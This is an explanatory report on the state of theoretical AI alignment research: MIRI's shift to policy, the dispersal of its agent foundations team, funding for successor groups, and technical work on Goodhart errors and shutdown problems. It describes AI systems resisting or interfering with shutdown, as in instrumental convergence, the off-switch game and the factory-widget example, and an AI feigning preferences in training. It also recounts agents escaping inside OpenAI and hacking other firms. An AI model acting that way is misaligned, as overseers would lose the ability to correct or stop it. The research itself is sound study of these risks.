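# Who still works on the alignment problems that pessimists consider central

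## Which problems are at issue, and what did the pessimists' institutions stop doing?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of it deals with current products, such as chatbots that flatter their users or coding agents that cheat on tests. In a narrower sense, the term refers to work on machines that do not exist yet. The *Research* page of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes the aim as building and deploying smarter-than-human AI "without causing an extinction-level catastrophe". MIRI is a nonprofit that did alignment theory for about a decade and now puts policy and public communication first.

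MIRI's best-known figures, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares, are pessimists in the sense that they think aligning superhuman AI is unlikely to succeed in the time available. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks there is a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left. This pessimism is limited to the technical work. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, protested in Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate* that "MIRI is not a doomer organization". Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) hold in *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to its own position, that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can still avert catastrophe.

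The pessimists' case rests on two older ideas, which Harms discussed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so making a machine smarter does not by itself make it kinder. Instrumental convergence is the observation that some means are useful for nearly every goal. Money is useful to both a coffee grower and a would-be celebrity, for example, and an agent with almost any goal does better if it stays switched on. Harms recalled one doubter, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects no self-preservation instinct in machines that did not evolve. Harms answers that a machine needs no such instinct to have a reason to stay on, only a task it cannot finish once switched off. If both ideas hold, even a slightly wrong goal in a very capable system is a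 serious problem, because the system has reasons to gather resources and resist correction.

### The four problems

Robust goal specification is the problem of stating or instilling a goal that still gives good results when a very capable system pursues it hard. Suppose a landlord tells a property manager to reduce tenant complaints. A tireless, clever manager who cares only about the number would disconnect the complaints line instead of fixing the boiler. Harms described two difficulties with this problem. Philosophers have not settled what is good, so we would not know what goal to give even a perfectly obedient AI. Developers also don't have such an AI. They reinforce a network until its behaviour looks right, which tells them little about what drives it. Corrigibility is a partial way around both difficulties. A corrigible AI accepts correction and shutdown without working against them,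 so developers can still fix a mistake in its goal.

Ontology identification means finding which parts of an AI's internal model of the world correspond to the things people care about. Suppose someone inherits a family business whose books are accurate but written in the late accountant's private code. The books record the wages owed to staff, but until the heir finds the right column, an instruction like "never let the wages fall behind" can't be tied to anything in them. The difficulty of the problem depends on how much an AI's concepts differ from ours, and people who take the problem seriously disagree about that. MIRI (2024) relayed a guess by the researcher John Wentworth that he and Yudkowsky differ mainly over whether an AI will use abstractions similar to human ones. Yudkowsky replied that he does expect similar abstractions in the predictive parts, which narrows the disagreement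 but doesn't resolve it.

Sharp capability generalization, which pessimists also call the "sharp left turn", is a fast rise in an AI's ability across many domains that its alignment does not survive. Similarly, a child who learns to drag a chair across the kitchen can reach every high shelf, including the one with the medicines, while any lesson about not taking sweets does not extend that far. As evidence that machines can pass quickly through the human range, Bensinger and colleagues point to the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the strongest. The example supports the claim about fast-rising ability, but only for a game with a clear score. It cannot show whether alignment would keep up, because Go programs have no alignment to lose. The wider pessimist case does not depend on a particular speed. Harms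 said that rapid self-improvement was never a "load-bearing" part of MIRI's argument; it is a reason to prepare in advance, since the warning might be short.

Theoretical guarantees are proofs that, under stated assumptions, a system or training process is safe in a defined sense. Such a proof can rule out a kind of failure, provided its assumptions hold. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit whose founders come from cryptography and other fields, argues that testing is essential for finding failures but cannot show that a whole class of serious failures will never occur. MIRI's governance researchers reach a related conclusion about evaluations, the standard tests of what a model can do. They say evaluations can establish a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum.

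### Why pessimists discount progress on current models

AI companies have become much better at getting their models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Pessimists mostly do not count this as progress on the four problems, for more than one reason.

One reason, as Harms explained to 80,000 Hours, is that an alignment method for superhuman AI has to work the first time it is used on a system capable of killing everyone. Engineers learned to build aeroplanes by crashing them and trying again, but every test of an alignment method before that point is on a weaker system. Training also shapes what a model does in the situations its developers thought to include, and good behaviour there is compatible with many different goals, including ones that would later lead the model to cause harm.

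Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, has a different reason. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) expects the dangerous systems to use a different and more powerful learning algorithm than today's large language models, one closer to what the human cortex does. If that is right, a technique closely tailored to language models may not work on those systems. This argument is more vulnerable than Harms's because it depends on a forecast about technology. It loses most of its force if language models turn out to lead to superhuman AI, whereas Harms's argument holds either way.

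Pessimists cite current models as evidence when the models misbehave, which invites the objection that they should count the successes too. For example, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post for the first anniversary of the book of that name (So8res is Soares's screen name), recounts how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. The asymmetry is partly defensible, because a failure in a weak system proves that this kind of failure happens, while a success leaves open what a strong system would do. But if superhuman systems grow out of current ones by small steps, then methods that hold at each step give some evidence about the next, and it is too strong to say that work on current models leaves the four problems "untouched". The dispute over sharp capability generalization is about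 whether the steps will be small.

### How MIRI got into this research and out of it

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. He came to believe this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in clear reasoning.

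From 2013 MIRI's focus was agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical work on what agents, goals, concepts and self-modification are, meant to apply to any AI design. According to *Our Team*, an older MIRI staff page, Soares was the main author of most of the technical agenda, including its 2014 overview and the 2015 paper "Corrigibility". "Corrigibility", a fair example of the style, considers an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent has an ordinary goal, it gains by keeping people away from the button, because a stopped agent achieves nothing. If it is rewarded for shutting down, it gains by getting the button pressed. The paper analyses utility functions meant to remove both incentives at once. A utility function is a numerical score over outcomes that the agent tries to maximise. These functions must also ensure that the shutdown behaviour carries over to any subsystem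 the agent builds and any change it makes to itself.

Logical induction, also from this period, concerns reasoners that have not had time to work out the consequences of what they know. It treats every logical sentence φ as a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's degree of belief in φ on day n is the price Pₙ(φ) at which it will buy or sell that share, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Very roughly, the reasoner meets the standard for logical induction if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and can lose only a limited amount ever makes unlimited profit against those prices. MIRI's researchers found an algorithm that meets this standard. Neither piece of work refers to neural networks, because the results were meant to hold for whatever kind of AI arrives.

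In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new, engineering-heavy research directions, and kept much of the work private for fear of speeding up AI. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. Agent foundations work continued on a smaller scale while MIRI regrouped. Yearly spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when the team was at its largest. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) put the low of the following years at $5.4 million, in 2022. So the retreat from technical work was well under way before MIRI announced a new strategy.

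MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced the new strategy in January 2024. Its three objectives were policy, communication and research, and he expected research to rank below the other two. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public was more willing to listen than they had expected. In the first MIRI newsletter since July 2022, Harlan Stewart mentioned an opinion piece by Yudkowsky that was the most viewed page on *Time* magazine's website for a week, and a Senate forum that the majority leader opened by asking each guest for their probability of doom.

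The update includes a dissent from a colleague at MIRI over the order of priorities. The colleague thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term and wanted more of it, including more empirical work, to support safety standards.

Agent foundations survived the update as one of several research programmes, but lasted only about five more months. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, no longer expected this type of work to produce significant results soon enough. By MIRI's account, its senior leaders weighed several alternatives, including giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. Under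 fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and administers money for a project that has no legal body of its own. The money would have been restricted to the group's use, and MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, a forecasting project. MIRI praised the team's work in the newsletter but did not explain why it decided against sponsorship. Abram Demski, one of those who left, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

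The decision is slightly at odds with the strategy, because a halt to AI development is worth most if somebody uses the extra years to solve alignment, and slow, theoretical research benefits most from extra time. MIRI can reply that having low hopes for one line of research does not mean giving up on all of them, and its later conduct partly supports this.

### What MIRI still does on the technical side

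MIRI has not entirely stopped doing technical alignment research. In December 2025 it told donors that it continues to support "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". The spring 2026 version of its *Team* page lists 26 leaders and staff. Four of them, Sam Eisenstat, Benya Fallenstein, Max Harms and Brian Abeyta, have a general research title and no stated link to governance. Titles are a rough guide to what people work on, so four is only an estimate of the number doing technical research.

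Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI's only target, because he thinks any other goal gives the system a reason to resist correction. He set out the framework while at MIRI, but Wilbin noted in a summary of the October 2025 interview that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea.

MIRI counts most of its governance work as research in its budget. Its median projection for 2026 was about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. Technical alignment gets an unstated share of the research money. The word "technical" can also mislead, because the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which Lisa Thiergart founded in February 2024, studies questions such as how one country could verify that another is keeping to an agreement on AI. Peter Barnett, one of its researchers, joined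 MIRI in December 2022 to work on alignment and later switched to governance. *Announcing* (2026), MIRI's June newsletter, lists six technical papers for a workshop at a major machine learning conference, all from this team. It also announces the launch of a daily AI news service for general readers.

A lack of money does not seem to be keeping the alignment side small. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI could afford a larger alignment team if its leaders saw a line of research they believed in.

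Others with a similar diagnosis have responded with more technical research instead. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* in June that researchers from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and people from Timaeus, an alignment theory group, had founded a nonprofit called Sequent because, they said, "alignment is not on track". Sequent has a portfolio of technical research bets that its founders consider under-resourced, and they hope it will produce methods that justify more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems.

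## Where did the researchers go, and do they have an institution again?

Abram Demski had no job lined up when MIRI's agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* on 8 August that he had applied for grants and looked for jobs, had secured nothing yet, and was going back to research anyway. He had also opened a Patreon page where readers could pay him monthly. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest tier to make a salary. Another urged him to add a tier at $10,000 a month, which that reader took to be the pay of one full-time alignment researcher. One person signed up for $500.

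Demski wanted to continue a programme he calls tiling agents. It concerns the conditions under which an agent that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that make it safe. He treats this as a problem of trust, because the agent has to rely on a successor at least as intelligent as itself, whose choices it can't predict in detail.

### The team since 2024

Demski is the easiest of the group to follow, because he publishes. In 2025 he had funding through Manifund, a website where donors pick projects to support. His *Understanding Trust Project Update* describes how he used it. In the spring he led a project with four mentees at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers join a researcher's project. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, co-authored his paper "Understanding Trust". The weekly meetings have continued, and outsiders can join. He recorded most of them, hoping to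 publish videos that explain the research, but admits he has been bad at that part.

In November 2025 Demski published *Condensation*, a review of a theory of concept formation by his former colleague Sam Eisenstat. A follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance*, came out of their conversations. So at least two members of the old team still work on each other's ideas.

Eisenstat has the steadiest visible arrangement, through MIRI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for a few wealthy donors, lists $103,000 for his research in 2024, $593,000 in 2025 and $500,000 in 2026. MIRI shared the first two awards with Ashgro, a charity that receives grants for other people's projects, and is the only recipient of the third. MIRI's staff page also lists him. He therefore seems to have a place at MIRI with money restricted to his research, which is roughly what MIRI's leaders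 considered and turned down for the whole team. They had lost hope in agent foundations, but apparently not in everyone who worked on it. The *Natural abstractions* entry in Shallow Review, a survey of alignment research, groups Eisenstat with John Wentworth and David Lorell in a line of work with the equivalent of one to ten full-time people.

Scott Garrabrant, the only member MIRI named when it announced the departure, is much harder to trace. In December 2024 he published a paper with Eisenstat and others on factored space models, a mathematical treatment of cause and effect. His name isn't on any SFF award from the 2024, 2025 or 2026 rounds. He may still have funding, since some SFF awards go to groups without naming the researchers, and private donors don't have to disclose their donations.

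Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, wrote in early 2026 that alignment is probably too hard for humans to solve any time soon, and that he was no longer up to date with the field. Jeremy Gillen, formerly on a different MIRI team, still does alignment research and describes it as "vaguely agent foundations". At least one person has moved towards technical work. A former manager of MIRI's communications team began studying alignment full time under Wentworth in January 2026, left MIRI around then, and applied to SFF as an independent researcher.

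### AFFINE as an umbrella

In the summer of 2024 some supporters tried to keep the agent foundations team together. They looked for charities that could receive grants on the researchers' behalf and discussed setting up a new organisation. They wanted the researchers to be able to raise their own money and choose their own direction, instead of depending on an institute whose leaders had lost hope in their work. But the team had no agreed leader or agenda, and not all its supporters thought it needed one. Some preferred a loose umbrella organisation for individual researchers, and feared that pressure to agree on a direction would leave people less free to follow their own best ideas.

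AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It first appears among SFF's awards in the 2025 round, with $165,000 for "technical research" and $79,000 for "algorithm design". At $10,000 a month each, the total would pay two people for a year, leaving almost nothing for an office or an administrator. That was too little for several researchers to live on, let alone build an institution, and they went back to applying for money separately.

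The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains how the sums were decided. For each applicant, every evaluator enters a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The donor, who that year was the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, enters similar curves for how much to defer to each evaluator. Software combines the two sets of curves, and the donor can make final adjustments. Evaluators sat on three panels, and the main panel of six included two of MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares. That panel accounts for only $43,000 of AFFINE's $244,000. A three-person panel with a special interest in freedom accounts for $161,000, and the rest came from an average of all the evaluators' curves.

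SFF publishes amounts by panel, not by evaluator, and the main panel also recommended $251,000 for Eisenstat, so the figures don't support the conclusion that MIRI's leaders turned down their former colleagues a second time. A simpler reading is that the panel preferred to back one researcher with a known programme over a network that was not yet an organisation.

### A month at Hostačov

By early 2026 AFFINE's most visible project was a school for newcomers. In AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), the organisers sought $179,520 to bring about 35 people to a Czech chateau for a month-long seminar. They did not expect the seminar to produce new research, and they thought it "very likely" that the year-long fellowship they hoped to add would end without a clearly promising result. They aimed to produce people who understood the problem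 well enough to attempt it later, explain it to governments or start organisations. On 16 February they announced that a private donor had covered the seminar. They were still seeking money for the full fellowship, which would take about ten of the participants and bring the total cost to $1.6 million.

Johannes C. Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, objected that the proposal did not explain what makes a person good at it. In his experience, students avoid the hard questions by studying something difficult but well defined, such as linear algebra. Mateusz Bagiński, who designed the programme, replied that people who know the existing work well can see which approaches fail and why. He conceded that most participants would probably not acquire the research skills Mayer had in mind. Mayer still thought the programme was worth doing and later served as one of its mentors.

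The seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 at Hostačov, in the countryside near Prague. AFFINE offered 30 free places, including food and lodging, and 30 people attended. If the seminar stayed within budget, it cost about $6,000 per participant. So many people applied that AFFINE also let remote participants follow the talks online. The 19 mentors included Demski, Richard Ngo and Vanessa Kosoy. Some mentors stayed for the whole month, while others visited or gave a remote talk.

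Participants mostly taught each other, because there are too few good mentors. They could use a custom app to list topics they were willing to explain, and anyone who wanted to learn one could book a session. The organisers believe that teaching an idea also makes people rethink it. Talks and workshops filled four days of the week, and participants ran their own sessions on two more.

The organisers had trouble persuading participants that nobody would judge them on output. Halfway through, they called a compulsory meeting to say that participants were spending far too much effort on presentable results and too little on the problem. Some participants wanted to work in policy or communication instead of research. The organisers first saw this as a flaw in their selection, but later decided to invite such people on purpose after hearing from them that the seminar had been more useful than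 governance events.

A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1 out of 10, its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6, and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. These ratings show that people liked the seminar but are little evidence of anything else, because there was no comparison group and people who apply to spend a month discussing alignment theory will probably enjoy it. The productivity rating is also mostly a prediction, since only four weeks had passed. Participants were still in contact with 7.3 others on average, which is more informative because it measures something they did, and is some evidence that AFFINE built a network. These numbers don't measure whether any of the thirty will do useful research, which would take years to find out.

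Benson-Tilsen had warned before the seminar that a month's learning might be partly wasted without the longer fellowship, since learning to approach the problem probably takes several years. The fellowship was still only a plan in the summer. AFFINE scheduled a second seminar for January 2027, said it was discussing a collaboration with another training organisation, and said it hoped eventually to build a hub to support several research groups. Its three core organisers were asking donors for two months of minimum wage so that they could prepare.

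Since then AFFINE has won $203,000 in SFF's 2026 round. That would pay for one more seminar at the first one's budget, but it is less than the $240,000 the organisers had said a seminar plus the barest version of the fellowship would cost. SFF labels the award "technical research", so some or all of it may go to researchers instead.

### Other small hosts

Several other groups now do parts of what MIRI did for theorists. SFF's awards give a rough idea of their size, although most may have other donors.

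| Recipient | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFFINE | none | $244,000 | $203,000 |
| Eisenstat's programme | $103,000 | $593,000 | $500,000 |
| James Payor | none | $202,000 | $207,000 |
| Dovetail | none | none | $1,019,000 |
| Iliad | none | none | $179,000, of which $159,000 is a matching pledge |
| Principles of Intelligence | none | $1,014,000, of which $994,000 is a matching pledge | $564,000, of which $482,000 is a matching pledge |

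A matching pledge pays out only if other donors give as well, so the last two rows overstate the money these groups could count on.

The surprise of the 2026 round was the award to Dovetail, an agent foundations group that Alex Altair leads. The award is five times AFFINE's and would pay about eight researchers $10,000 a month each for a year, before overheads. If any group has just received enough to become a proper employer for this work, it is Dovetail. But one award is a weak basis for hiring people into research that takes many years, and Dovetail does not bring the MIRI team back together.

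Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, already looks more like an institution. It runs fellowships, and Bagiński came through the 2024 one with Benson-Tilsen as his mentor. It also employs researchers, including Ari Brill, a former astrophysicist who builds mathematical models of how AI systems form internal representations of the world. Brill has written about a project there that applies physics to the study of neural networks. In the 2026 round it is also the charity that receives the grants for a new Alignment Journal and for Iliad, which organises conferences on the mathematics of alignment. Demski wrote "Understanding Trust" for the 2024 conference. Principles of Intelligence was also discussing a collaboration with AFFINE. Its interests are much broader than agent foundations, however, so a theorist there would be one of many kinds of researcher.

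Orthogonal, another small agent foundations group, seems to have shrunk. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* records a $55,000 grant from SFF to Orthogonal in July 2023, and SFF lists no grants under that name in its three latest rounds. Two of AFFINE's three core organisers, Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer, come from Orthogonal.

Other theorists have no institution beyond a charity that processes their grants. James Payor, who works on the foundations of formal verification, received about $200,000 from SFF in each of the last two rounds. Wentworth and Lorell received $258,000 and $230,000 in 2025, but neither name appears in the 2026 list.

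### Salaries, colleagues and freedom

The most obvious benefit MIRI gave its theorists was a salary that did not depend on a yearly application. MIRI spent more than $5 million a year, which was a lot for this field, although only part of the money went to agent foundations. By contrast, the Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its 2026 main round on 22 April and expected to announce the results in September. A researcher with no other income has to get through those five months and then apply again the next spring. Researchers also have to do the work of applying themselves, which took up part of Demski's 2024.

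An institution can also spread the risk of failure by pursuing several lines of research and moving people from one that fails to another. A grantee whose only line of research fails has to persuade a funder to pay for a new one. Geoffrey Irving, who left the UK AI Security Institute to work on a portfolio of alignment bets, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that no single bet is all that likely to work. MIRI was big enough to offer this protection, and it considered giving its agent foundations team a different focus before deciding to part with the team. The protection therefore depends on leaders who still believe some kind of research is worth moving people to.

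Losing the institution did less damage to collaboration than one might expect. Demski and Eisenstat still discuss each other's work, and Demski has found co-authors through a camp for newcomers. Teaching has probably suffered more. A newcomer can spend a month at an AFFINE seminar or a few months on a camp project, but neither is a job where they could learn from an experienced theorist over several years. Eisenstat's programme and Dovetail might have room for a few people to learn that way.

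In return, the researchers gained the freedom to work in public. Demski wrote that MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out on highly secretive research. The idea was that something would happen if the researchers found something good enough, but he never knew what. He also thinks secrecy slowed the research down, because nobody outside could respond to it. He said he would work openly instead, and he has done so through open meetings and posts on condensation. Under MIRI's 2025 appeal for donations, one commenter called withholding most of its work a poor strategy for raising money from the public.

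Some supporters of the split also hoped that theorists would find it easier to raise money without ties to MIRI's politics. The 2026 awards offer little evidence of that. AFFINE, Eisenstat, Payor and Dovetail received $1.93 million between them, about $1.8 million of it from Dustin Moskovitz, who also gave MIRI $10 million. Tallinn, who had paid for the whole 2025 round, contributed $130,000. Both donors took part in the same process, so Tallinn might have given more if Moskovitz hadn't taken part. Even so, if Moskovitz lost interest, most of these researchers could be looking for money again at the same time.

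## Who works on specifying goals that hold up under strong optimization?

Goodhart's law is the pattern in which a measure that tracks something well in ordinary use stops tracking it when someone tries hard to improve the measure. For example, a lazy property manager judged on the number of complaints would fix a few boilers and stop, and only a clever and determined one would disconnect the complaints line. Part of the effect is arithmetic and appears even when nobody is trying to cheat.

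Suppose an AI chooses among many plans. Each plan has a true value V, which nobody can observe, and a score U = V + E, which the AI can see. The value V and the error E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the AI picks a plan that scores 4, the plan's expected true value is 2, because V and E each account for half of the score on average. About one plan in 400 scores that high. An AI that searches much harder might find a plan that scores 8, as about one in 130 million does, and that plan's expected true value is 4. With errors like these, stronger optimization widens the expected gap between score and value from 2 to 4, but it still leads to a better choice.

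Heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare only slowly, can remove the gain altogether. Suppose the density of the error falls off like 1/x⁴ while the true value is still normal. A plan could score 40 because of a high true value or a large error. Under the normal distribution, a true value near 40 is less likely than one near 0 by a factor of about 10³⁴⁷, so in practice the error explains the whole score. A plan with true value v needs an error of u − v to reach a score of u. When u is large, the error's density at u − v is about 1 + 4v/u times its density at u. Averaging v with that weight over the normal distribution gives an expected true value of about 4/u, which is 0.4 at a score of 10, 0.1 at 40 and 0.01 at 400. A plan picked at random has an expected true value of 0, so the AI that searches hardest gains almost nothing.

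Real errors may also depend on value. The manager who cuts the phone line, for example, scores well because doing so ruins what the landlord wanted. Pessimists expect a superhuman system to search among plans people haven't imagined, where nobody knows what the errors look like.

Researchers working on this do not expect to write down an error-free score for an AI to maximize. Vanessa Kosoy wants a theory of agents good enough to prove when an AI will pursue the right goal. Others want AIs that let people fix a bad goal, and Steven Byrnes wants to give AIs motives that do not amount to maximizing a single number.

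### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy, of the Technion's mathematics faculty in Israel, and Alexander Appel make up the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Their learning-theoretic agenda is a mathematical theory of agents meant to cover both humans and AIs. They hope to define what it means for one agent to be aligned with another, then prove that a training method produces an aligned agent. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated the whole effort at three full-time people. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors to pay for a third member of CORAL, but the appeal raised nothing.

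Learning theory usually assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. An agent in the physical world can't meet that assumption, because an exact model of the world would be far larger than the agent. In the AXRP podcast episode *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explained that she and Appel devised infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem. An ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability distribution over what will happen, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent has a convex set of them, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. It values an action by the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set gives.

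A household robot can carry the laundry down a hallway where children are playing or take a longer route through the garden. The garden route gives a certain reward of 0.6. The hallway gives 0.9 if the children move aside and 0.2 if they don't. If the robot puts the chance that they move aside at 60%, it expects 0.62 from the hallway and goes that way. But children are hard to predict, and they may change their behaviour in response to the robot. If the robot knows only that the chance is between 30% and 90%, its worst-case expectation for the hallway is 0.41, and it takes the garden route. It can still use precise probabilities for the laundry basket, because physics makes the basket's motion predictable.

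Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, asked how fast such an agent can learn. Each of the agent's models assigns a set of distributions to every action, and nature may pick any distribution from that set in each round, even to hurt the agent. They measure regret, which is the best worst-case reward that a true model guarantees per round, multiplied by the number of rounds T, minus the agent's total reward. They count a problem as learnable if some algorithm keeps regret below a constant times Tᵖ, with p less than 1, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

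Whether that is possible depends mostly on a quantity they call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it measures the regret per round that an agent may suffer under models it can't yet tell apart from its current beliefs, even if it chooses its actions as well as possible. The coefficient depends on a tolerance ε, which sets how much two models may differ and still look alike. The agent can learn if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the agent's prediction errors add up slowly enough. No algorithm can learn if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

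The prediction algorithm works like a betting market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy trace partly to MIRI's work on logical induction. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then profit reliably, so the odds cannot stay wrong for long. One extra bettor makes money whenever the market predicts more reward than arrives, which keeps the total overestimate from growing faster than about the square root of T. This is the part closest to the worked example, since an agent that picks whatever looks best tends to pick what it has overrated.

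Appel and Kosoy applied the theory to two known problems. For robust linear bandits, the older bound on regret grew with the square of the model class's dimension, while the new one grows in proportion to the dimension. For learning over T episodes, with S possible states, A possible actions and H steps per episode, the bound changes from about H²(SAT²)^(1/3) to about H(S³AT)^(1/2). The new bound grows more slowly with T, but if constants and logarithms are left out, it becomes the smaller of the two only after about S⁷A/H⁶ episodes. For a toy world with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, that is 400 million episodes. Both formulas are upper limits, so real performance could be better. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one with similar regret exists.

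For the pessimists' problem, the larger gaps are in what the theorems assume. The agent knows its reward function from the start, so the bounds limit errors in predicting reward, not errors in the reward itself. In the episodic problem, the agent also gets a fresh start each episode. An agent can have low regret and still make a few terrible mistakes early on, which is acceptable in a game but not if one of them kills everyone. Kosoy lists the handling of "traps", meaning dangerous and irreversible events, among the theory's unfinished parts.

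Critics can fairly object that this work is far removed from the neural networks that companies train. Kosoy replies that making language-model agents safer is not a viable route to aligned AI, and that nobody can be confident about which approach is promising until the theory of agents is complete. She also hopes that one branch of the agenda will explain why deep learning generalises so well, or lead to competing algorithms with guarantees.

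Kosoy's current candidate for an alignment method is physicalist superimitation. Roughly, the AI would work out what a person is trying to achieve and pursue it with more ability than the person has. This addresses goal specification, but it relies on a theory of agents as parts of the physical world. Under that theory's monotonicity principle, an agent can be indifferent to whether a computation happens, or want it to happen, but can't want it not to happen. Yet people do want some computations not to happen, such as a simulation of a person suffering. Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the theory, and every fix she knows of requires accepting some strange philosophical conclusion. The agenda aims to solve the whole problem that pessimists describe, but its proofs so far cover only some of the groundwork.

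### Letting people correct the goal

If people can always switch an AI off and change its goal, they can correct a Goodhart error. University researchers have studied the off switch mainly by modeling an AI that is uncertain about human values, an approach associated with Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. In the off-switch game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows the plan's value will allow it in the good case and stop it in the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. A robot that aims to serve the person's goals but is unsure what they are therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

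Two papers in Arb Research's list weaken this result. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Andrew Garber and colleagues, shows that a robot with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. *Off-switching not guaranteed*, by Sven Neth, points out that an AI might not value learning about our preferences, or might doubt that waiting would reveal them. MIRI's researchers have the more basic worry that the robot has a reason to defer only while it is uncertain, and a very capable system may soon conclude that it has learned all it can from us. If it started with a wrong idea of how human behaviour reflects human values, it will then be confident in a mistaken view of what we value.

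Universities still work on value learning, but it is a small part of their safety research. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley devoted one of ten sessions at a June workshop to value learning. In another session, Cassidy Laidlaw presented AssistanceZero, which trains an assistant to infer what a person is building in Minecraft and help without being told the goal. It is a real advance in scaling such methods, but in a setting where the assistant cannot resist correction.

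Elliott Thornley, an academic philosopher, instead asks what preferences would leave an agent with no reason to interfere with its shutdown button. He published a theorem in 2024 that explains why ordinary preferences are not enough. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the theorem's six assumptions, which include that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by reasoning backwards from the end, and that it does not care in itself whether someone has tampered with the button. Under these conditions, the agent acts on its preferences between the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that result from its choices, so an agent that expects to achieve more while running will tend to prevent shutdown.

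Thornley proposes removing the preferences that cause the trouble. His agents have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Such an agent prefers making ten widgets to making nine if it runs equally long in both cases, but it has no preference between a short run and a long one. If it found the two runs equally good, adding one widget to either would make it prefer that run, but Thornley's agent would still have no preference.

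Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will shut down a factory AI early. It makes 3 widgets if they do and 10 if they don't. By giving up one widget, it can interfere with the shutdown button and cut the chance of early shutdown to 5%. An ordinary maximizer interferes, because doing so raises the expected number of widgets from 6.5 to 8.65. Thornley's agent compares its options separately for each run length. Interfering leaves it with 2 widgets instead of 3 if it is shut down early and 9 instead of 10 if it isn't, so it doesn't interfere. Thornley proved that, given some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its choices change the probabilities of different run lengths.

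He and four colleagues also trained simple agents in small grid worlds. The reward shrank whenever an agent repeated a run length it had chosen before, so the best strategy was to vary the length at random and collect as much as possible each time. The agents learned to do both. One objection is that a capable system might behave this way in training without having the preferences. Thornley can answer that the pattern is much simpler than human values, so developers can reward it accurately, and that an agent which acquires it early has no preference for surviving that would give it a motive to pretend.

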